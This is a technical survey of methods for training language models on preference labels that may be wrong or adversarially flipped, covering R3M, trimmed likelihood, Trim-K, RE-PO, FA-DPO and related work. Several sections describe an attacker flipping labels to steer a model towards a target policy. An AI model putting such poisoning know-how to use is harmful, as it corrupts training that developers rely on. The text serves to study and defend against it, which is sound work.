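Random flips are correctable because they affect every kind of pair equally often. Real mistakes may all fall on long answers or on the clearest pairs, or someone may have chosen them to steer the model. A more cautious assumption is that most labels are right but a small minority may be wrong in any way. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) let an attacker inspect the dataset and change up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. This is useful even when there is no attacker, because a method that withstands the worst possible choice of errors also withstands any accidental pattern of the same size. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how many labels are wrong, whereas for random flips it was each label's chance of being reversed.

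### R3M: a separate correction for each pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every pair its own correction $\delta_i$ inside the Bradley–Terry model, so that the probability of the recorded label becomes $\sigma(m_i + \delta_i)$. A positive $\delta_i$ means that something other than the reward, such as prejudice or a slip, favored the labeled winner. With free corrections the model could explain every label without learning any reward, so their method, R3M, charges for them. It minimizes

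$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[-\log\sigma(m_i+\delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|\Big], \qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

over the reward model and all the corrections together. Each unit of correction costs $\lambda$. The first bit of correction lowers the loss at a rate of $1-\sigma(m_i)$, which is the pair's ordinary gradient weight. A correction therefore pays for itself only on pairs whose gradient weight exceeds $\lambda$, and all the others get exactly zero.

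Training alternates between two steps. With the reward model fixed, the best correction for each pair has a formula:

$$\delta_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} - m_i\right).$$

Then the corrections stay fixed while the reward model takes a gradient step. The formula takes almost no compute. Substituting it into the loss gives a gradient weight of $\min(1-\sigma(m),\, \lambda)$, so R3M is equivalent to the ordinary loss with each pair's gradient weight capped at $\lambda$.

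| Fitted margin | DPO weight | R3M weight, $\lambda=0.5$ | $\delta$, $\lambda=0.5$ | R3M weight, $\lambda=0.1$ | $\delta$, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.100 | 2.2 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 2 | 0.100 | 4.2 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.500 | 5 | 0.100 | 7.2 |

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, 50 wrong labels supplied almost nine-tenths of the total weight. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 cuts their share to 44%. Under R3M, unlike under the mixture likelihood, the weight never falls back towards zero on labels that the model contradicts, so training can still correct the model when it is confidently wrong. The loss also stays convex in the margin.

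A large $\delta$ marks a suspect label, but it contains no information beyond the fitted margin. Ranking pairs by $\delta$ is the same as ranking them by how strongly the model's prediction contradicts the label, and $\lambda$ only sets the margin at which $\delta$ becomes nonzero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, every pair has a $\delta$ of 2.2 at the start of DPO, before the model has learned anything.

The ceiling also reduces the influence of honest minority votes. If 88 of 100 careful evaluators prefer A, the true margin is 2.0, but R3M estimates it as 2.6 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 4.3 with $\lambda = 0.1$.

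### The guarantee and the experiments for R3M

Bukharin and colleagues prove their guarantee for a finite table of rewards, one for each combination of prompt and answer. With $D$ entries in the table and $s$ corrupted labels among $n$, the squared error of the learned rewards (averaged over the comparisons in the data) is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{s + D}{n}.$$

On clean data the error would be of order $D/n$, so corruption does not change its order as long as $s \le D$. With 1,000 prompts and four answers each, that allows 4,000 corrupted labels, which is 4% of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons but 0.4% of a million. The hidden constants are large, and include a factor of about 90,000 if margins and corrections can together reach 5.

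The theorem is also weaker support for R3M than it looks. It sets the penalty coefficient on corrections to $\lambda = 1$ in the notation above. Gradient weights are always below 1, so no correction reduces the loss by as much as it adds in penalty. Every fitted $\delta$ is therefore zero, and R3M is identical to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The theorem shows that ordinary training tolerates a few bounded corruptions, so the case for R3M has to come from experiments.

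Bukharin and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots, with simulated teachers that made different kinds of errors. The harshest teacher reversed the labels on the clearest pairs in each batch. The table gives the trained robot's return as a fraction of the return from training on the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Clearest pairs reversed | HalfCheetah: ordinary / R3M | Ant: ordinary / R3M | Hopper: ordinary / R3M |
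|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M usually did better, though many of the gaps were smaller than the spread between runs. Both methods failed at a 25% error rate, where the errors were no longer sparse.

R3M also helped when the teacher followed Bradley–Terry exactly but with choice probabilities closer to 50/50. On Ant, for example, it raised the return from 0.67 to 0.85. Those labels contain no corruption for $\delta$ to correct, so some of R3M's advantage must come from something else, possibly the larger margins that the ceiling produces.

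For language, the team trained Llama-2 7B with DPO on unaltered human labels. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before preference training, on 800 prompts per task. R3M won 64.1% of the time on dialogue and 62.1% on Reddit summaries, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for plain DPO. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so R3M's leads are probably real but could be due to chance. A cruder method trained DPO once, dropped the pairs with low fitted margins and trained again. It did about as well as R3M on summaries (62.6%) but worse than plain DPO on dialogue (55.1%).

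R3M gave a positive $\delta$ to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs, and Claude's choices matched those labels less often than the rest. Both percentages depend on $\lambda$, which the team tuned, and on how far training had pushed the margins, so they are not error rates.

### Trimmed maximum likelihood

A blunter response to suspect labels is to leave them out. Mandal and colleagues choose the reward parameters $\theta$ and the set $S$ of labels to keep at the same time:

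$$\max_\theta \;\max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N}\; \sum_{i\in S} \log P_\theta(\text{label}_i).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the method ignores the 5% of labels that are least probable under the fitted reward. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the 95% of labels that best fit the current reward and refitting the reward to those labels. It stops when the likelihood barely improves. Neither step can make the fit worse, but the algorithm may not find the best solution.

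Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, proved that stopping short does little harm. Their result covers logistic regression, which is what Bradley–Terry becomes when the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. If an attacker changes only labels, $\varepsilon$ is below some small constant, and extreme feature values are very rare, the error in the weights is

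$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\| = O\big(\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

once the number of labels is well above $d/\varepsilon^2$. No method can guarantee an error of smaller order than $\varepsilon$, so trimming is within a logarithm of the best possible.

Mandal and colleagues let the attacker alter the outputs as well as the labels, so their algorithm first discards pairs with outlying features. They then analyze how corruption affects the trained policy, whose shortfall depends on how well the data cover the possible behaviors. With full coverage, the shortfall grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Under two weaker conditions, it grows like $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For 1% corruption, that means 0.1 or 0.32 instead of 0.01, ignoring constant factors. Their only experiments are preliminary simulations in a grid world.

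A single pair shows how trimming can help or hurt. Suppose 100 evaluators vote honestly and split 88–12 for A, a true margin of 1.99, and the method drops the five votes that fit worst.

| What happened to the votes | Recorded split | Ordinary fit | After trimming five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88–12 | 1.99 | 2.53 |
| Five votes for A became votes for B | 83–17 | 1.59 | 1.93 |
| Five votes for B became votes for A | 93–7 | 2.59 | 3.84 |

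Trimming nearly eliminates the effect of wrong labels that go against the majority. If no labels are wrong, it discards correct labels that disagree with the majority and so exaggerates the margin. If the wrong labels agree with the majority, it keeps them and removes most of the remaining labels that disagree. The theorem allows all three outcomes because it guarantees only that the estimation error stays roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$.

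### Why more data does not remove worst-case errors

Suppose 80% of the recorded votes on a pair favor A. If 5% of the labels were flipped at random, the share favoring A before the flips was $(0.80-0.05)/0.90$, or 83.3%. The only uncertainty is sampling error, which is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 votes and 0.14 with 100,000.

If instead someone changed up to 5% of the votes in an unknown way, the honest share could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, and the true margin anywhere from 1.10 to 1.73. All of these can produce the same recorded votes, so no method can tell them apart. Collecting a hundred times as many votes would estimate the 80% more precisely but would not narrow the range around it.

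That is why the guarantees have different shapes. The bound for rDPO falls to zero as the data grow, for any known flip rate below 1/2. The trimming bounds have the form

$$g(\varepsilon) + \frac{c}{\sqrt N},$$

and only the second term shrinks. The bound for R3M behaves the same way. If the number of wrong labels $s$ is a fixed share of $n$, then $s/n$ stays constant.

More data does help if the number of wrong labels doesn't grow in proportion to the dataset. An attacker who controls 500 labels has less influence on a larger dataset, but careless annotators who mislabel 5% of pairs will still mislabel 5% of a larger one.

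### Trim-K: removing the pairs that could do the most damage

R3M and trimmed maximum likelihood both treat badly fitting labels as suspicious, which an attacker can exploit by making the honest labels fit badly. Yang and colleagues avoid this by not looking at the labels. Their method, Trim-K, defends DPO against an attacker who can flip up to $K$ of the $N$ labels.

In a log-linear policy, let $v$ be the features of the labeled winner minus those of the labeled loser. The gradient of the loss on that pair is $-\beta(1-\sigma(m))\,v$. Flipping the label changes the sign of both $m$ and $v$, so the gradient becomes $\beta\sigma(m)\,v$. The difference is

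$$\beta\sigma(m)\,v + \beta\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,v = \beta v.$$

The margin cancels, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector at every stage of training. The length of that vector, $\beta\|v\|$, is the pair's impact score. A developer can compute it before training, and an attacker can't change it by flipping the label. Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but reduces their weight, most for the highest scores.

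The highest-scoring pairs are the ones whose answers differ most, and many of them are correct and informative. Yang and colleagues therefore split the gap between Trim-K's gradient and the gradient on full, clean data into two parts. The trimming bias is the error from removing pairs even when every label is right. The surviving attack is the effect of flips among the pairs that remain. With scores in descending order $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, the two parts are at most

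$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j + K s_{K+1}\right)}_{\text{trimming bias}} \quad\text{and}\quad \underbrace{\frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}}.$$

In plain DPO, $K$ flips can shift the gradient by at most $\frac1N\sum_{j\le K}s_j$. That sum also appears in the bound on the trimming bias, so the explicit bound for Trim-K is never better than the bound for plain DPO. In practice the trimming bias can be much smaller than its bound, because the remaining pairs often carry the same information as the removed ones. But whether Trim-K helps is an empirical question, and Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank the methods.

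Their main test used the same setup as their test of rDPO, with 30% of the labels flipped. Some runs added a penalty that pulls the weights back towards the reference model. The table again gives distances from clean-label DPO, where lower is better.

| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
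| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trim-K works very well in the middle column, where the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that the method removes. The remaining 0.018 is all trimming bias, since Trim-K had the same score when it removed those pairs from clean data. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with many good ones, and did worse than plain DPO. Dr. DPO did far worse still, at 1.066, because it gives more weight to pairs that agree with the model, and these include flipped pairs once the attack has shifted the model.

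Smaller runs repeated the targeted attack on three datasets, with 6,000 training pairs from each. The distances here cover only two answers per prompt, so they can't be compared with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
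| Anthropic helpful-harmless | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, none of these defenses improved on plain DPO. With 30% flipped, the penalty provided nearly all the protection, and trimming added little. In a further test with 20% flipped, the team chose the $K$ that gave the policy closest to the clean policy, which a real defender would not have. In eight of nine runs of Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice was to remove nothing.

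The fixed shift also applies only to log-linear policies. In a neural network, the effect of a flip depends on the current parameters, so scores computed before training go out of date. In a test with a small network, recomputing them every 500 steps reduced the distance for Trim-K with penalty from 0.115 to 0.106. The distance with the penalty alone was 0.141. Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune a language model.

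### When the errors are common and point the same way

Wrong labels can be rare in a dataset and still be the majority for one type of comparison. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 labels are correct and concern pairs with large margins. The other 200 compare a short, accurate answer with a long, wrong one, and in 120 of these the evaluator prefers the wrong answer because it is longer. Only 12% of all the labels are wrong, but 60% of the labels in this group are.

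The ordinary fit puts the wrong answer ahead by 0.41. R3M with $\lambda = 0.5$ widens the lead to 0.69. R3M gives a positive $\delta$ to the 80 correct labels in the group but not to the 120 wrong ones.

Trimmed maximum likelihood does worse, even with $\varepsilon$ set to exactly 12%. The method starts from the ordinary fit, under which the 80 correct labels are the least probable in the whole dataset. It drops all of them and 40 of the wrong ones, which leaves 80 unanimous votes for the wrong answer and no upper limit on its margin. Dropping the 120 wrong labels would have fit equally well, so the likelihood does not favor the right solution.

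Trim-K's scores do not depend on who won, so it does not single out the correct labels. If it removes some of the group, the rest will still favor the wrong answer by about 60–40. If the group has the highest scores, Trim-K removes 120 of its pairs, the most the budget allows, and the remaining 80 probably also split about 60–40.

The guarantee of Mandal and colleagues rules out this problem by assuming that enough comparisons bear on every feature, relative to $\varepsilon$, that corrupted labels cannot dominate any one of them. A developer can check how often a feature varies in the data, but needs outside evidence, such as a judge who checks the facts, to find out whether most of the labels that depend on it are wrong.

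## Error rates that differ between annotators and between pairs

Suppose two annotators each label half of a dataset, and one gets 5% of the labels backwards while the other gets 35% backwards. A method with a single flip rate applies the 20% average to both, so it gives the careful annotator's labels too little weight and the careless one's too much. An average is also misleading when error rates differ between pairs, as the example of easy and hard pairs showed for rDPO. Trimming can't use these patterns either, because it assumes nothing about which annotators make more mistakes or which pairs they make them on. Other methods estimate a separate error rate for each annotator or each kind of pair. Estimating these rates without a trusted set requires something else to compare the labels with.

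### Estimating the annotators and the answers together

If a developer knew the right answers, measuring each annotator's error rate would be a matter of counting. If the developer knew the error rates, it would be easy to weigh the annotators' votes and work out the most likely answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated both at once, for errors in patients' records. The procedure starts from a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

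1. Score each annotator against the current answers.
2. Recompute the probability of each answer, giving more weight to annotators with better scores.

This is an example of expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting models with hidden quantities. Each round makes the recorded labels at least as probable under the model as before, but the procedure can settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution overall.

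A vote from an annotator with accuracy $a$ gets weight $\log\big(a/(1-a)\big)$. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time prefers A, and two who are right 60% of the time prefer B. The weights are 2.20 for A and 0.41 + 0.41 for B. If both answers were equally likely to be better before the votes, A is better with probability 0.8, even though a majority vote would choose B.

How often annotators agree depends on how accurate they are. If the three err independently, the good annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while the two weak ones agree with each other only 52% of the time. We can calculate the accuracies from these three rates, as long as most annotators do better than chance. The calculation fails if annotators make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes increase agreement and make the annotators seem more accurate than they are.

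Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, trained a classifier while estimating the annotators' scores, and added its prediction to the sum as one more vote. Their goal was to detect cancer in medical images by learning from radiologists' opinions, and they acknowledged that two of their assumptions don't quite hold. Radiologists' errors aren't independent, since nearly all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer, and some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion than at others.

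On its own, the Dawid–Skene method needs several labels per item, and *REALM* (2026) points out that it is undefined when each item has only one, as is usual in preference data. Adding a classifier makes one label per item enough to start, because the classifier's predictions replace the missing annotators' labels.

### RE-PO: a reliability for each annotator

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, applied this idea to DPO. Annotator $k$ has a reliability $\eta_k$, the probability that a label from this annotator records the honest preference. Let $p = \sigma(m)$ be the model's probability for the labeled winner. The probability of the recorded label is then

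$$\eta_k\, p + (1-\eta_k)(1-p),$$

which is the mixture likelihood with a flip rate of $1-\eta_k$.

The expectation step computes the probability $c$ that a label is right, given the model's opinion and the annotator's record:

$$c = \frac{\eta_k\, p}{\eta_k\, p + (1-\eta_k)(1-p)}.$$

Suppose the annotator's reliability is 0.8 and the model gives the labeled winner a probability of only 0.3. The label is either right, with a joint probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or reversed, with a joint probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The probability that it is right is therefore $c = 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14) \approx 0.63$. The label is still more likely right than wrong, even though the model favored the other option, because the annotator is reliable enough to outweigh the model's prediction.

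The maximization step trains the model on a weighted loss,

$$c\,\ell(m) + (1-c)\,\ell(-m),$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss. This is label smoothing with a different amount of smoothing for every pair, here 37%. The gradient weight is $c - p$, or 0.33, compared with 0.70 under plain DPO. The table shows how the same label would fare if it came from other annotators.

| Annotator's reliability | Probability that the label is right | Gradient weight |
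|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

Because RE-PO recomputes $c$ for every batch, $c - p$ is exactly the gradient weight of the mixture likelihood. RE-PO's contribution is a way to learn a separate flip rate for each annotator. Whenever the reliability is above 1/2, $c$ is larger than $p$, so training on a suspect label still moves the model slightly towards that label. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' statement that when $c$ is close to zero, the loss reverses direction and pushes the model towards the true preference.

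The maximization step also sets each annotator's reliability to the average of $c$ over their labels. Suppose the annotator above gave four labels, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The values of $c$ are 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.63, so the new reliability is 0.87. In practice, RE-PO moves only a tenth of the way to the new value after each batch, here from 0.80 to 0.81.

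At the start of DPO training, $p$ is 1/2 for every pair, so $c$ equals the annotator's estimated reliability and the update leaves that estimate unchanged. RE-PO can adjust its reliability estimates only after training has moved $p$ away from 1/2.

### When the reliability estimates are right

Cao and colleagues prove that repeating the update leads to the true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, meaning $p$ already equals the honest preference probability for every pair.

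The estimate of an annotator's reliability depends heavily on the model's calibration. In the earlier example, honest labels favor A 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, so 74% of the recorded labels favor A. A calibrated model recovers the true reliability of 0.8. A model that puts the preference for A at 80% gives 0.9, because it counts some of the flips as honest disagreement. A model that puts it at 100% gives 0.74, because it counts every honest vote for B as a mistake.

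To test the estimates, the team took GPT-4o's labels as the truth, reversed varying shares of them at random, and trained a small Qwen model. The estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones. The method assumes that each annotator's labels are flipped at random, so this test confirms that it works when its model of the errors is correct.

### What RE-PO achieved

The main experiments used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with reference answers. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length. SimPO and CPO are variants of DPO that need no reference model.

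| Loss | Mistral 7B: standard | Smoothed | RE-PO | Llama 3 8B: standard | Smoothed | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO beat the standard loss in all eight comparisons and label smoothing in six. The IPO comparisons are weaker evidence than the rest because RE-PO's version of IPO is a different method from IPO even when every label is trusted. RE-PO turns any loss into a probability by comparing the loss on the label with the loss on the reversed label. For IPO's squared loss, this produces a logistic loss without IPO's finite target.

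None of these results involves differences between annotators. The datasets don't record who labeled what, so the experiments treat all the labels as coming from one virtual annotator. The rationale is that a pool of annotators has the same overall reliability as one annotator with the pool's average reliability. This is true of the pool, but labels from the 95% annotator and the 65% annotator get the same treatment. With only one virtual annotator, RE-PO becomes the mixture likelihood with a single flip rate, learned during training.

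The gain also depends on the settings. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate on Mistral by 7.0 points with a starting reliability of 0.9 and an update of one-tenth per batch. At the seven other settings tested, the gain was between 1.6 and 4.9 points.

On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, the full RE-PO method raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The gains were similar with a different judge. But they may not come from estimating a separate reliability for each annotator, because the baseline was plain DPO rather than RE-PO with one shared reliability. Most of the learned reliabilities were close to 1, and some were much lower. The main peak of their distribution moved with the starting value, which wouldn't happen if the estimates had converged as the theorem describes. The ranking of the annotators is therefore probably more trustworthy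 than the reliability values.

Some of the labels that RE-PO rates as probably wrong do look wrong. In one example, the response was supposed to be only a number from 1 to 14 identifying the topic of a text. The response labeled as worse gives the right number and a short explanation, while the one labeled as better gives the same number, then invents further problems and solves them, some incorrectly. RE-PO estimated a 0.037 probability that this label was right.

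### Judging annotators before training

Developers who have several labels per pair can estimate which labels are reliable without using the model's predictions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Dawid–Skene estimate before training starts. For each annotator, it estimates nine probabilities, one for each combination of the true label (A, B or a tie) and the recorded one. An annotator who avoids taking sides, for instance, has a high probability of recording a tie when one response is better. The method, called RGPO, then drops the pairs it classifies as ties and gives the rest more weight if reliable annotators agree on them. With the simplest scaling, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, and a pair on which annotators split evenly still has 0.5.

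On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from DPO's 35.6% to 38.3% for Llama 3 8B, and from 50.8% to 52.0% for a Qwen model. In the Llama runs, most of the gain came from the new labels, since RGPO without the weights reached 37.5%. The new labels also shrank the dataset by raising the share of ties from 12% under a simple vote to 29%. Removing doubtful pairs may explain part of the benefit, although dropping the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence gave a win rate of only 36.1%.

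The estimates are unstable for annotators with few labels, and Huang and colleagues attribute most of the very low reliability scores to this. Their second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify annotators, so they used each label's position in the record (first, second and so on) as a stand-in. The resulting scores, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, are therefore for positions rather than individual annotators.

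Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest a way to judge ordinary users, who usually label a pair only once. Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. If one answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, attentive users will choose the stronger model's answer more often, while people who click at random will choose it half the time. With attentiveness $\eta_j$ between 0 and 1, user $j$ chooses it with probability

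$$\tfrac12 + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the stronger model's win rate among fully attentive users. An EM procedure estimates the attentiveness of each user, and the developer keeps only the labels from attentive ones.

The method requires a value for $\mu$. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu = 0.6$, or barely attentive ($\eta_j = 0.2$) with $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li propose measuring $\mu$ with a few tens of expert labels. But if the true value is 0.6, an estimate from 50 labels has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the gap between an attentive user and a random one is only 10 points. The approach is more practical when the two models differ a lot. Even then, someone who prefers the weaker model's style will look inattentive.

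All these methods assume an annotator is equally accurate on every pair, or at least on every pair with the same true answer, so an annotator who happened to receive the hardest pairs will look less reliable than one who received easy pairs.

### FA-DPO: an error rate that depends on the pair

Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary with the content of the pair and ignore who labeled it. In their method, FA-DPO, the flip probability is a logistic function of a few features:

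$$\varepsilon(x) = \sigma\big(\omega_0 + \omega \cdot h(x)\big).$$

The features in $h$ measure the length of the answers, their perplexity (how poorly the model predicts the text) and their implicit rewards. For each of these, FA-DPO uses the average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them. The absolute difference in implicit rewards is the size of the fitted margin. Since every feature stays the same when the two answers are swapped, the flip probability can't depend on which answer won. FA-DPO can therefore learn that evaluators make more mistakes on long answers, but not that they favor the longer one.

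For an illustration with made-up coefficients, suppose the flip probability is $\sigma(-3 + 0.5L)$, where $L$ is the average length in hundreds of words. It is then 8% at 100 words, 27% at 400, 50% at 600 and 62% at 700. FA-DPO puts the pair's own flip probability into the mixture likelihood, so the gradient weights are those of the mixture:

| Fitted margin | 100 words (8%) | 400 words (27%) | 600 words (50%) | 700 words (62%) |
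|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0 | −0.12 |
| −2 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.04 |

When the estimated flip probability is 1/2, the label has no effect on training. Above 1/2, the label's weight is negative, and training pushes the model towards the labeled loser. This makes sense if the estimate is right, but if the estimate at 700 words is above 1/2 and the true rate is 40%, training pushes the model towards the worse response in most of those pairs.

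### Two theorems that lean on each other

Xu and colleagues prove a consistency theorem: with unlimited data, minimizing the FA-DPO loss on flipped labels gives the same preference model as minimizing the ordinary loss on clean ones. This extends the earlier result for the mixture likelihood to flip rates that vary. Like that result, it requires that the flip probabilities already be correct and that none be exactly 1/2.

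A separate theorem shows that gradient descent quickly finds the right coefficients for the flip model if the features vary enough and the preference model is already accurate. Each theorem covers learning one model when the other is already right, so neither covers FA-DPO, which learns both together.

The difficulty, as with a single flip rate, is that different combinations can explain the same labels. A 74% split fits an honest preference of 90% with 20% flips just as well as one of 74% with no flips. FA-DPO chooses between these explanations by how well each fits a smooth function of a few features, and nothing guarantees that real mistakes follow such a function. (With one label per pair and no assumption of this kind, separating errors from close calls is impossible.)

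### FA-DPO's experiments

Xu and colleagues flipped labels in two datasets, after removing the pairs with the closest scores from UltraFeedback. They used a randomly initialized logistic model to give each pair a flip probability and reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8, adjusting the model so that the desired share of labels was flipped. They deliberately left FA-DPO's flip model incomplete by giving it only the length features. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked clean test pairs correctly.

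| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO | HH-Golden: DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

FA-DPO was almost unaffected when 40% of the labels were flipped, which no method could manage if the flips were random. In this experiment, every pair above the threshold had a reversed label and every other pair had a correct one, so a flip model that learns this rule can correct the reversed labels. The result shows that FA-DPO can learn a simple rule of roughly the form it assumes. People don't mislabel every answer above a certain length, so the result is little evidence of how much FA-DPO would recover from human mistakes.

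FA-DPO's advantage was less consistent when measured by the quality of the written answers. On HH-Golden with 40% flips, FA-DPO won 78.6% of comparisons with the starting model and DPO won 26.9%. On UltraFeedback the figures were 69.8% and 64.4%, even though DPO's ranking accuracy there was close to chance. With no added flips, the two methods had nearly the same win rates on UltraFeedback.

FA-DPO normally trains the policy for a while, fits the flip model to what the policy has learned, and then alternates between training the two. On HH-Golden with 20% flips, accuracy was 97 to 99% with this warm-up. Without it, accuracy was 77 to 85%, at best about the same as plain DPO.

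### Reliability-Weighted DPO: a weight for every pair

Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives each pair its own reliability $\eta_i$ and uses no features or annotator identities. The probability of the recorded label has the same form as in RE-PO. Like R3M, RW-DPO penalizes every correction, in this case through a penalty on each reliability below 1.

After an ordinary DPO fit, RW-DPO divides all the fitted margins by a robust estimate of their spread. Labels that match the model's predictions, or conflict with them only mildly, keep a reliability of exactly 1, and stronger conflicts lower the reliability. The penalty levels off and stays finite even for a complete reversal ($\eta_i = 0$), so with suitable settings RW-DPO will reverse a label that conflicts strongly with the model's prediction. R3M's penalty, by contrast, keeps growing with the size of the correction.

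Their language-model runs used milder settings. A label's reliability started to fall when its margin was 0.85 spreads below zero. The first update gives a reliability of 0.66 at 2 spreads below zero and 0.58 at 4. These settings therefore reduced the influence of suspect labels without reversing any of them.

The corrections were accurate in simulations in which only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels. RW-DPO caught 95% of the flips, and 91% of the labels it flagged really were wrong. On the language model with random flips, it caught only 30 to 31% of them, and at least half of its flags fell on correct labels. The win rates against DPO trained on clean labels held up anyway:

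| Labels flipped | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, uses the model's margin to divide each pair's weight among three possibilities: a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. It did as well as RW-DPO, even though it spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added, so finding wrong labels is probably not the only reason they work. They also reduce the influence of labels that contradict the model, whether those labels are right or wrong, which may itself help.

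### When the model decides which labels to believe

RE-PO, FA-DPO and RW-DPO differ in what they attach an error rate to, but they all use the model in training as the judge.

| Method | Error rate belongs to | Judged against |
|---|---|---|
| RGPO | Annotator | Other annotators' labels |
| Cai and Li | User | A known win rate |
| RE-PO | Annotator | The model in training |
| FA-DPO | Features of the pair | The model in training |
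| RW-DPO | Individual pair | The model in training |

The mixture likelihood already discounts correct labels that contradict a bad shortcut, and learning the error rates can make this worse. Suppose a model favors longer answers and gives the longer one a probability of 0.9 in every pair. One annotator always chooses the longer answer. Another checks the facts and chooses the shorter answer half the time. RE-PO's update will drive the first annotator's reliability towards 1 and the second's towards 0.5. At 0.5 the gradient weight is zero, so the model stops learning from the only annotator whose labels could have corrected it. If the fact-checker chose the shorter answer more than half the time, the reliability would fall below 0.5 and RE-PO would train the model on the opposite of those labels.

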